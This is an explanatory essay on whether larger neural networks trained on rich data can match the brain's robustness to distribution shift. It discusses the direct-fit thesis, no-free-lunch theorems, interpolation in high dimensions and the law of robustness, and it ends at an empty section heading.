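# Can larger neural networks trained on rich data match the brain's robustness?

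## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a nonlinear function of the total. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, uses a formula called an objective function to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights mostly stay fixed, and the network has to deal with inputs that its examples did not include.

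A brain also learns by adjusting connections, and it has far more of them. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, estimate about 300 million adjustable synapses in each cubic millimetre of cortex and over 100 trillion in the whole brain. They also forecast that better models and richer training data may eventually bring networks close to the human brain's robustness, although they think both are subject to the same limit. Testing either claim requires defining some terms.

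The data a system learns from usually differs at least slightly from the data it later encounters. This difference is called a distribution shift, and robustness is how well performance holds up under a stated shift. A robustness figure means little unless the shift is specified, because a system can perform well under one kind of shift and badly under another. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it.

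A familiar object at an odd angle is a spatial example. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object from 3D models, some upright and some rotated. People and machines chose between two names for each picture. People with unlimited viewing time chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects, about as often as for upright ones. Five large vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would score 50%. The experimenters picked nearly half of the rotated views because another network, EfficientNet, had misnamed them, which biases the test somewhat against networks. On the remaining rotated views, the best of the five still reached only 82%, while people stayed close to 100%.

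Speech played fast is a shift in time. In *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023) had 14 young adults repeat slow, clear Dutch sentences that software had shortened. At 40% of the original length, the listeners repeated 99.8% of the keywords correctly. At about a sixth of the original length, they repeated 41.9% correctly, with individual scores from 12.5% to 84.4%. In *AIx Speed*, Kawamura and Rekimoto (2023) compared 140 American listeners with a speech recogniser built on the network Wav2Vec2. Both transcribed English sentences at various speeds up to double. Above normal speed, both made more errors as the speed rose, and their error curves correlated at 0.9977. This correlation covers only a handful of speeds and compares the curves' shapes, not their heights. Below normal speed, the recogniser got worse but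 the listeners hardly did.

People also keep learning during such a test. According to *On-line plasticity in spoken sentence comprehension*, listeners adapt within 10 to 20 sentences to speech compressed to as little as 35% of its original duration. A recogniser with fixed weights cannot adapt this way unless its design lets earlier input affect how it handles later input.

It is harder to say what is out-of-distribution for a person, since nobody has a list of everything a person has seen and heard. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the shift by its effect on people. Its measure is the drop in human accuracy from undistorted to distorted pictures (after a logit transformation), divided by the standard deviation of the scores on undistorted ones. This puts blur, low contrast and other distortions on one scale. But a shift then counts as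 large only if it lowers human accuracy, so a change that ruins a network's performance but hardly affects people would register as almost no shift.

### Direct fit

Students learn from statistics textbooks to avoid models with too many adjustable numbers, because these fit the noise in the data as well as the underlying rule. The model still needs enough numbers to capture that rule. If the data come from a parabola, y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x², three are enough. Anyone who recovers them can extrapolate, which means predicting y for values of x far from the observations, as long as the same rule holds there.

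Hasson and colleagues think this picture suits the laboratory, where the experimenter supplies a narrow range of data, but is misleading about the brain. Suppose that a learner samples the world so widely and densely that almost any new case falls among old ones. It can then place the new case by its neighbours, using local operations such as averaging, without knowing the rule. The interpolation zone is the region of possible inputs spanned by the training examples, and the extrapolation zone is everything outside it. They argue that dense sampling turns problems of extrapolation into problems of interpolation, because it expands the interpolation zone until little of practical interest lies outside. They use the term "direct fit" for learning that relies on very many parameters and dense samples of the world and does not try to learn the underlying rules. They count both brains and neural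 networks as direct-fit learners and liken them to natural selection, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding the problem.

Hasson and colleagues use the example of FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters, which is fewer than the synapses they count in one cubic millimetre of cortex. It was trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people and scores 95 to 99% on common benchmarks, including on people who were not in the training set. They attribute this accuracy to the training set's broad coverage of faces. They say that if East Asian faces were left out of the training set, the same network would show the "other-race effect" known from human observers, who recognise faces of unfamiliar groups less well.

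"Direct Fit to Nature" lists five conditions for direct fit to succeed. First, the world must have structure. The paper cites a 2016 experiment in which a network trained on pictures with randomly shuffled labels reached nearly 100% accuracy on those pictures but did not generalise to new ones at all. The same network generalised well when trained on the same pictures with correct labels. Second, sampling must be dense and wide, since a model fitted only to faces seen from the front will do poorly on profiles. Third, the model needs a high-dimensional code, with millions of adjustable weights and each feature of the world spread over many units, so that similar things have similar codes and the model can interpolate between them. Fourth, the objective must be useful. A network can learn to sort photographs of faces by identity or by eyelash length, but sorting by eyelash length has no use.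 Fifth, training needs regularisation, a pressure towards smooth or sparse solutions that stops the model from fitting noise. The paper suggests that the genome may supply much of this regularisation in living things.

Of the items on this list, a larger network supplies only the high-dimensional code, which is presumably why the forecast includes rich data as well as better models. Density is the weak point, because a failure can always be blamed on sparse sampling unless someone measures how densely the training set covers the world before testing the network. Without that measurement, no result could count against the thesis.

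### The simulations

To illustrate the two zones, Hasson and colleagues trained a small network on a sine curve. It had one input unit for x, three hidden layers of 300 units each, and one output unit for y. The network therefore had 902 units and about 180,600 weights (300 + 300 × 300 + 300 × 300 + 300), although a sine function with a single free parameter describes the curve exactly. All 10,000 training points had x between -5 and 5. The 10,000 test points were new and ranged from -15 to 15, so roughly two-thirds of the test range was outside the training range. The network's predictions were as good as the sine function's between -5 and 5 but poor outside that range.

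In the next simulation, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, received 100 successive values of a wave, covering one second, and had to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), excluding exactly 3 and 4. The trained network continued waves of 3 and 4 Hz correctly but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6 Hz. The interpolation zone here is the band of training frequencies, so a prediction counts as interpolation when the wave's frequency lies inside that band, even though the predicted values come later in time than those the network received.

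In the third simulation, Hasson and colleagues used a curve that is a sine between -5 and 5 and an arbitrary path, generated by a random walk, from there out to -15 and 15. They retrained the network from the first simulation on 30,000 points from the whole range, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new points from the same range. A scientist who had worked out the sine rule from the middle stretch would have made wrong predictions on both sides of it. The network did not extrapolate here either. Wider sampling extended the range in which it could predict accurately, even though no simple rule described the whole curve.

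All this illustrates the thesis more than it tests it. One dimension is easy to cover because 30,000 points on a line 30 units long give about 1,000 per unit. The same spacing over a square 30 units on each side would take 900 million points, and a single FaceNet picture has 145,200 dimensions, one for each number in it. Direct fit can work on such data only if real faces fill a very small and orderly part of the space of possible pictures, and Hasson and colleagues assume something similar. The simulations also did not involve brains. The paper by Hasson and colleagues is a review, and its argument that brains learn by direct fit rests on analogy and on other people's findings.

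Failure outside the training range depends not only on the range but also on the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. One common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves, under certain assumptions about training, that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks soon settle into a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin and out of the data, so they cannot follow a wave there. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) also attributes the failure to a mismatched inductive bias and proposes a different unit function as the remedy.

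Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, kept the same units and changed only how the network receives x. They scaled x to run from 0 to 1, trained on values below 0.7 of a sine wave with 24 cycles, and tested on the rest. The network could not fit even the training data when x was an ordinary number, but it continued the wave to the end of the range when x was a row of binary digits. This success is limited to a single architecture and artificial, exactly periodic signals. Results were much worse at 17 cycles, and the predictions do not extend past the end of the coded range. Powell and colleagues propose no mechanism. It is also debatable whether this is extrapolation, because the method requires every digit to have taken both values during training, so the test inputs were new combinations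 of digit values the network had already seen.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a more general condition: a network extrapolates correctly when it can represent the generating rule exactly and the training data are enough to identify that rule uniquely. For instance, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training it on three of them will not produce the other forty-seven. Hasson and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they treat networks only as interpolators. Their point still holds in practice, because outside constructed examples there is seldom reason to expect that a network can represent the real-world rule exactly.

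### The forecast and the limit

Immediately after discussing the recurrent network's failure at unfamiliar frequencies, Hasson and colleagues write that increasingly sophisticated models with rich training data "may eventually approximate the human brain's exceptional robustness to broadly-distributed spatial and temporal ...". They don't specify when this might happen or how close the approximation must be, so no single failure can refute the forecast, and evidence can only make the outcome look nearer or further off.

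The phrase about broadly distributed structure is also vague. For structure spread over time, the article's discussion of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, helps clarify it. Hasson and colleagues say that the model's capacity to learn dependencies across many words does not compare with the human ability to integrate information from several senses over hours, days and years, which is much harder than following fast speech. For structure spread over space, the odd-angle test is probably representative, because rotating an object changes its whole layout and not just its local texture.

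The other half of the claim is that networks and brains both remain limited by the no free lunch theorem, under which no learning or search method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. According to the article, both learn ad hoc solutions for a narrow region of problems, and "a single architecture cannot excel in every domain". In the article's analogy with species, evolution fits an organism to its ecological niche, the range of conditions in which the species can sustain itself, such as the deep sea or the desert, and an organism moved out of its niche may perish.

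The forecast that networks will close the gap between the two kinds of learner is consistent with a limit on both. Either claim could be wrong while the other holds. Networks might never close the gap, even though both kinds of learner have limits, or they might perform well over so wide a range of problems that "narrow" stops being a useful description. How much the limit matters depends on what counts as narrow. The problems people care about may be a tiny fraction of all possible problems, in which case a system could excel at every one of them without violating the theorem.

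Hasson and colleagues say that human thought at its best finds global rules and reaches qualitatively new situations, which direct fit alone cannot do. They add that nobody yet knows how far such deliberate reasoning goes beyond the fast, automatic processes from which, in their view, it must arise. If it goes far beyond them, then part of the brain's robustness comes from something that dense sampling does not provide, and rich data would not be enough to reproduce that part.

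### Four meanings of "match"

The plainest meaning of matching the brain's robustness, and the one that best fits the forecast's wording, is equal accuracy under the same shift. Networks increasingly meet this standard. *LAION-C* (2025), a test using heavily distorted pictures, reports that the best vision models now equal or surpass human observers, though people still beat most models on some of the distortions. The comparison also depends on how long people can look at each picture. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, people with unlimited time took about two seconds per picture. When the picture appeared for only 40 milliseconds, followed immediately by a flickering noise pattern, human accuracy on rotated objects fell to 69.8%, about the same as the vision networks' 67.1%.

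A stricter reading asks for the same errors. Two observers can each fail on a third of the pictures and fail on different thirds. The usual measure is error consistency, which takes the share of items on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed share, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected from two unrelated observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. For a network at 67.1% and a person at 69.8%, $c_{exp}$ is about 0.57. κ is 0 if the two are right or wrong together on 57% of the pictures, as their accuracies alone would produce, and 1 if they are right or wrong together on all of them.

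The vision networks met the standard of equal accuracy with the hurried observers but not the standard of equal errors. The five networks scored 80.0% on the rotated views that EfficientNet had named correctly and 54.2% on those it had misnamed, so the views that were hard for EfficientNet were also harder for them. People showed no significant difference between the two sets. The networks' errors were also more consistent with one another's than with those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. All five networks misidentified a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but most people did not. People had more trouble than the networks with a jellyfish whose outline resembles a lampshade. The fine pattern on its body was enough for the networks to identify it.

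This comparison is less informative when accuracy is very high. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, about the same as people who could take their time, so it made few errors to compare. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that agreement on easy pictures may look high only because errors are rare. On harder pictures, they find that no model agrees with people nearly as much as people agree with each other.

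A match can also mean equal robustness from equal experience. Hasson and colleagues judge FaceNet's accuracy on faces to be superhuman, but it was trained on pictures of 8 million people, while a person knows roughly 5,000 faces. The best of the five vision networks in the rotated-object test had trained on 3.6 billion images and still scored only 70.1% on the rotated objects. A person viewing one image a second, without sleep, would need 114 years to see that many. Hasson and colleagues predict that FaceNet would perform more like a person if its training set held 5,000 identities and a few million pictures, but *Direct-fit to nature* reports no test of this. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* takes up the direct-fit idea with animals that have had little visual experience. Even for chicks, what counts as experience is open to dispute.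 A chick hatches with circuits that evolution has shaped over a very long time, and a researcher who counts that history as training data will judge the comparison differently from one who counts only experience after hatching.

The broadest reading, equal breadth in one system, requires a single network with one set of weights to hold up over the whole range of tasks and shifts that one brain handles. FaceNet recognises faces but cannot transcribe speech. The recogniser tested by Kawamura and Rekimoto showed a decline in performance much like that of listeners when speech was sped up, but its performance differed from theirs as soon as speech was slowed down. A large enough collection of specialised networks might equal people on each individual test and still not meet this standard. This is also the only one of the four readings that the limit addresses directly, since a ceiling on what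 a single architecture can do does not rule out building another architecture for the next task.

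## What the theorems say about interpolation and no free lunch

Two different results share the name "no free lunch". Wolpert's 1996 paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, is about supervised learning, in which a learner receives correctly labeled examples and must then label new inputs. In 1997 he and William Macready published a theorem about search, in which an algorithm tries candidates one after another to find the best-scoring one. Hasson and colleagues cite the search theorem, but their claim that a single architecture cannot excel in every domain is about learning, so it needs the 1996 result.

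### The theorems on learning and search

Wolpert measures off-training-set error, which is the error on inputs that were not in the training data, and assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. Loosely speaking, he shows that for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower expected error on as many possible target functions as the other. This holds even for algorithms that nobody would use. People commonly choose between algorithms by cross-validation, in which they set aside part of the labelled data, try several algorithms on that part and keep the one with the fewest errors. Keeping the one with the most errors, which Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation, beats cross-validation on as many targets as it loses.

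Functions that take three bits and return yes or no illustrate the reason. There are eight inputs, from 000 to 111, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for every input except 110 and 111, and these six answers fit the rule "yes if at least two bits are 1". Four of the 256 functions agree with all six answers, one for each way of filling in the last two. If all 256 functions were equally likely before the learner saw any answers, these four are still equally likely afterward.

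| True answers for 110 and 111 | Learner answers yes, yes | Learner answers yes, no | Learner answers no, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 right | 1 right | 0 right |
| yes, no | 1 right | 2 right | 1 right |
| no, yes | 1 right | 0 right | 1 right |
| no, no | 0 right | 1 right | 2 right |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

A learner that follows the majority rule answers yes twice and averages 50%, which is also the average for a learner that flips a coin. Different training answers would not help, because each of the 64 possible sets of six answers leaves the same four completions.

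Leaving out the inputs already seen makes a large difference. If the test used all eight inputs, a learner that had memorised six answers would average 87.5%, and one that ignored its training data would average 50%. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares leaving out seen inputs with studying only search algorithms that never try the same point twice. Leaving them out suits a discussion of robustness, which is mostly about inputs unlike those in the training data.

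The scoring rule matters too. Wolpert notes that some algorithms beat others on average when the penalty is squared error. If yes is 1 and no is 0 in the example, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 each time, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5.

In the search version, suppose that exactly one of the eight inputs has the answer yes, each is equally likely to be the one, and an algorithm must find it by checking one input at a time. Every order of checking takes 4.5 checks on average. But if the yes is always among the first four inputs, an algorithm that starts there averages 2.5 checks, and one that starts with the last four averages 6.5. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well on a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation,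 meaning that shuffling a function's values among its inputs always gives another function in the set. They add that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

### From the theorem to a single architecture

To get from Wolpert's theorem to Hasson and colleagues' conclusion, one needs an argument of roughly this form:

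1. Averaged over all possible problems, with equal weight on each, every learner does equally well on unseen inputs.
2. An architecture, together with its training procedure, is one such learner.
3. So if it does better than average on some problems, it does worse than average on others.
4. Some of those other problems belong to the domains in which people want it to excel.
5. Therefore a single architecture cannot excel in every domain.

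Wolpert proved the statement about averages, and the trade-off between problems follows from it by arithmetic. Treating an architecture as a learner needs some further justification. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes a general recipe, such as "out of a given set of functions, choose the one that best fits the data", from the same recipe with the set specified. The general recipe has guarantees relative to any set of the right form, while the no free lunch results apply once the set is fixed. An architecture with its usual training more or less fixes the set, so treating it as a learner seems acceptable.

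No theorem supports the remaining statement, the one about the domains people care about. In the three-bit example, suppose the majority rule has a 70% chance of holding on both unseen inputs, and each of the other three completions has a 10% chance. A learner that follows the rule then averages 80% accuracy on those inputs, and one that always answers the opposite averages 20%. The theorem still holds for the equal-weight average, but the completions are no longer equally likely, so that average doesn't give either learner's expected accuracy.

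The conclusion does hold if "every domain" literally means every possible problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a version of the theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, under which every learner has some problem on which it will probably do badly but another learner would make no errors. But the possible problems include labellings with no pattern, and failing on those does no harm.

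### Do real problems look like all possible problems?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that they do not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that produces a given string of data. There are few short programs, so at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. An equal-weight average over all problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. From this they derive their own no free lunch theorem. If a dataset is large enough and its labels are random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can fit the labels appreciably better than guessing. A big enough network can still memorise random labels, as in the shuffled-label experiment that Hasson and colleagues cite, but it has to store about as much information as the labels contain.

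Real labels are much easier to compress than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on several tabular datasets and on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, then used each network to compress its dataset's labels. In most cases the compressed file, including the network itself, was much shorter than random labels would need.

They also trained convolutional networks on tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. These networks are designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be related. Each row of a table was turned into a picture with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels were not especially related. The networks still did well, and a mathematical bound based on how far the networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

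Language models also showed a bias towards simplicity. GPT-3, released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the formulas generating them grew longer, and this bias was stronger in its largest version than in much smaller ones. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences more often than chance would.

Practitioners usually choose a different architecture for each kind of data. Goldblum and colleagues argue that this choice can itself be part of one learner, so the practice need not be a consequence of the no free lunch theorem. They calculate that if someone uses 20,000 held-out examples to pick the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's accuracy on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out accuracy, with a probability above 99%. They also combined a small vision network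 that does well on small datasets with a large one that does well on big datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did about as well as the better network in both settings. They conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about which inductive biases to build in.

This shows that an equal-weight average over all problems does not describe real ones. It is weaker evidence that one learner can serve every domain people care about, because people chose which datasets to collect and publish, and those are probably easier to learn than most. The reply also still assumes that simple rules hold in the world, since that is where a learner that prefers them does well. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out that no set of functions can be justified without some assumption about the world.

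A preference for simple rules may also fail to settle the answers on the unseen inputs. The six answers in the three-bit example fit the majority rule, but they also fit "yes if the third bit is 1 and at least one of the others is". That rule is about as short, but it gives no for 110, where the majority rule gives yes. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish whether a learner generalises on a given problem from whether a trained model fails on out-of-distribution inputs, and their argument is about generalisation. They also describe a limit on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, that is unrelated to no free lunch. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many of the short algorithms that would generalise well.

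### The same theorem for brains

A person is also a learner in Wolpert's sense. If all 256 functions are equally likely, a person playing the three-bit game will average 50% on the last two inputs, just as a network will. A larger brain or a longer evolutionary history would not change that.

So the theorem does not rule out a network that matches a person. A network that gave the same answer as a person to every question would have the same accuracy on every problem, and Wolpert's averages would still be equal. Whether networks close the gap on natural problems depends on how well each learner's inductive bias fits the world and on what data each receives.

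### The interpolation zone in many dimensions

Hasson and colleagues' case for direct fit requires dense sampling to bring nearly every new input into the interpolation zone. In their sine simulation, this zone was the range between the smallest and largest training values. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard generalisation of this range to higher dimensions, the convex hull. A point lies in the convex hull of the training set if it is a weighted average of training points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

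In high dimensions, new points almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training points. A point in the hull must lie within the training points' range on every coordinate. If 1,000 training points and one new point come from the same distribution, the new point has a 2/1,001 chance of having the largest or smallest value on a given coordinate. With 1,000 independent coordinates, it has only about a 14% chance of being extreme on none of them, and to lie in the hull it must also not be extreme in any other direction.

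For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to 1 if the number of training points is above

$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if it is below. With 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points. FaceNet's 200 million training pictures would be enough for only about 67 dimensions if faces filled a ball evenly. These figures are only rough, because the theorem describes a limit. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even without any distribution shift.

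Real faces do not fill a ball, and Hasson and colleagues' argument depends on their occupying a small, orderly part of the space. Balestriero and colleagues show that new points can still fall outside the hull even then. A curve is one-dimensional, but if it bends through 100 dimensions, its hull has 100 dimensions, and a new point on the curve will usually fall outside the hull of the old ones.

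They also looked inside ResNet-18, a vision network that had trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs and that converts each picture into 512 numbers. They picked some of these numbers at random and counted how many test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures:

| Pictures | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
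| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's networks nearly always extrapolate, and that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate that a network will perform badly.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks they measured in the wrong coordinates. He imagines two nerve cells, each of which responds most strongly to a different position on a line and less to positions further away. On the line, the hull of two training positions contains every position between them. Plotted by the activity of the two cells, the same positions form an arc. The hull of the two training points is then the straight segment joining the ends of the arc, so every position in between lies outside it.

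He then trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To compress the activity of the 128 units in each network's last hidden layer, he used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and reconstructs them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to reconstruct the activity without losing accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, most test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. But being inside the hull was a poor guide to whether the network would classify a picture correctly, and closeness to training pictures was a better one.

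Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, measured how far test pictures lie outside the convex hull of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the distance was between 1% and 27% of the hull's diameter. When they replaced each test picture with the nearest point in the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, and people also found the pictures hard to make out. Moving a picture into the hull evidently removes some of what makes it recognisable.

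If the zone is the convex hull of the raw pictures, Hasson and colleagues are wrong about where networks work, because networks do well outside that hull. Their claim could still hold if the zone is defined by distance, so that networks do well on inputs close to their training examples in coordinates that reflect what matters for the task. This version is harder to test because the network learns its coordinates from the same training data, and may place an unfamiliar view of an object close to training pictures of something else. That may have happened with the rotated stretcher that five vision networks classified as a matchstick.

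There is also a theorem that expresses a trained network's output in terms of its training examples. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, discuss and extend a result by Pedro Domingos about gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights. With squared error and very small steps, the output for a new input x after training for a time t is

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^t \big(f_s(x_n)-y_n\big)\,K_s(x,x_n)\,ds$$

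Here $f_0$ is the untrained network, and $f_s(x_n)-y_n$ is the network's error on training example n at time s. $K_s(x,x_n)$ measures how much a weight change that alters the output for $x_n$ also alters the output for x. Each training example therefore raises or lowers the output for x, and has a larger effect if the network treats the two inputs as similar.

Courtois and colleagues found that networks solved simple tasks perfectly but failed far from their training examples on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary. The formula by itself does not predict such failures, because it holds for any model trained this way, including a straight line fitted to points, which extrapolates correctly when the true relation is linear.

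### What architecture does beyond the data

Two-layer ReLU networks continue in straight lines far from their data because each unit's output bends at only one boundary. A straight path away from the origin eventually crosses the last of these boundaries, and the network's output cannot bend after that. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* also proves that the remaining error in the line's slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fit the predictions just outside the data almost perfectly, with R² always above 0.99.

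If the target is linear, extrapolating in a straight line can be correct. Under the same assumptions, the network learns a linear target everywhere if its training data extend in every direction from the origin. If the training inputs have only positive values on some coordinate, or always the same value, the network may extrapolate incorrectly. The researchers relate this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Such a collection lacks some combinations of features, so a network trained on it may misclassify a camel on grass.

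Networks built from tanh units, which level off for large positive and negative totals, also fail far from the data because their output flattens to a constant. A two-layer network of units that square their input can continue a quadratic curve correctly, but a four-layer network of the same units fails because stacking layers produces higher powers.

For periodic signals, *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* proposes a unit called Snake:

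$$\text{Snake}_a(x) = x + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax)$$

The x term makes the unit's output rise steadily, which helps training, and the squared sine adds a ripple whose frequency depends on a. The paper proves that a wide enough network with one hidden layer of these units can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the entire real line. A network with a = 10 continued a sine wave beyond its training data at the right frequency, though with a slightly wrong height. Replacing ReLUs with Snake units in a vision network trained on CIFAR-10 left accuracy about the same. Ordinary test scores may therefore not reflect the choice of unit, even though that choice determines how a network behaves far from its training data.

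The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the set-up and found that training often made the network's frequency too high and missed the correct solution. When training also had to set *a*, the network could not learn even the Snake function itself. The method works best for someone who already knows that the signal repeats and roughly how often, which is much of the answer. For Hasson and colleagues' forecast, this means that a network will not learn how to continue outside a range from denser sampling within it.

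### Size and smoothness

"Interpolation" has a second meaning in machine learning. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) uses it to mean that a network fits its training data exactly, noise included, wherever new inputs lie. A network with more weights than it needs can fit the same data exactly in many ways, and its inductive bias determines which of them training finds. A geometric consequence, according to *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022), is that two classifiers can agree everywhere in the convex hull of the training data and disagree outside it. Changing a classifier's behaviour outside the hull while keeping it the same inside takes extra parameters. Those parameters make the right behaviour outside the hull possible, but also endless wrong ones, so the result still depends on how training goes.

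Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how many parameters a model needs in order to fit its data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input anywhere in the input space. A model with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change its answer much when the input changes slightly. For n training examples with d numbers each, and a model f with p parameters, the law is

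$$\text{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde\Omega$ omits constants and logarithmic factors, σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below that noise.

The law rests on three assumptions. First, the model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, which must not be astronomically large. Second, the labels must contain some noise that the inputs do not explain. Third, the input distribution must satisfy isoperimetry or be a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function of a random input is very close to its average for nearly all inputs, as is true for points drawn from a high-dimensional bell curve or sphere.

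To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are random, +1 or -1. Isoperimetry makes it difficult for a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L to be near +1 on many inputs and near -1 on many others, so the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(-nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

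MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. With the hidden factors and ε/σ set to 1, a model with 60,000 parameters, one per picture, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least √784 = 28. Lowering the bound to 1 takes about 47 million parameters, and halving the bound always requires four times as many parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke think the pixel count overstates the real dimension of the data. They assume MNIST has 15 to 150 dimensions, which means a network would need about 1 to 10 million parameters. In 2018 experiments on networks trained to resist small perturbations of MNIST digits, accuracy on perturbed digits rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.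 They call these comparisons highly speculative.

The law is a lower bound, so a model with enough parameters can still be jagged. It applies only to models that fit their data better than the noise level, so stopping training at that level avoids it. The need for so many parameters also depends heavily on the assumption of isoperimetry. Without it, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that a number of parameters proportional to n, rather than nd, may be enough.

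Das and colleagues have since extended the law from squared error to the error measures common in classification, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), which itself connects the law to accuracy on new, perturbed inputs. *Does Order Matter* also describes a bound for almost any data distribution, under which the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). For MNIST with all 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so the bound barely constrains the Lipschitz constant. With 15 dimensions, it is about 2. This general bound is much weaker than Bubeck and Sellke's, so it matters whether natural images satisfy isoperimetry, and nobody has established that they do.

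Even where the law holds, it concerns small changes to an input, and many natural shifts are large. Turning an object on its side can change as many pixels as replacing it with a different object. A smooth model must give similar answers to similar pictures, but it must also be able to change its answer over the distance that separates one kind of object from another. If a rotated view is that far from every training picture, the model can give it any label without becoming less smooth. The law also doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a model with a small Lipschitz constant can be wrong about the rotated view and every picture close to it.

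## People and networks shown the same distorted images

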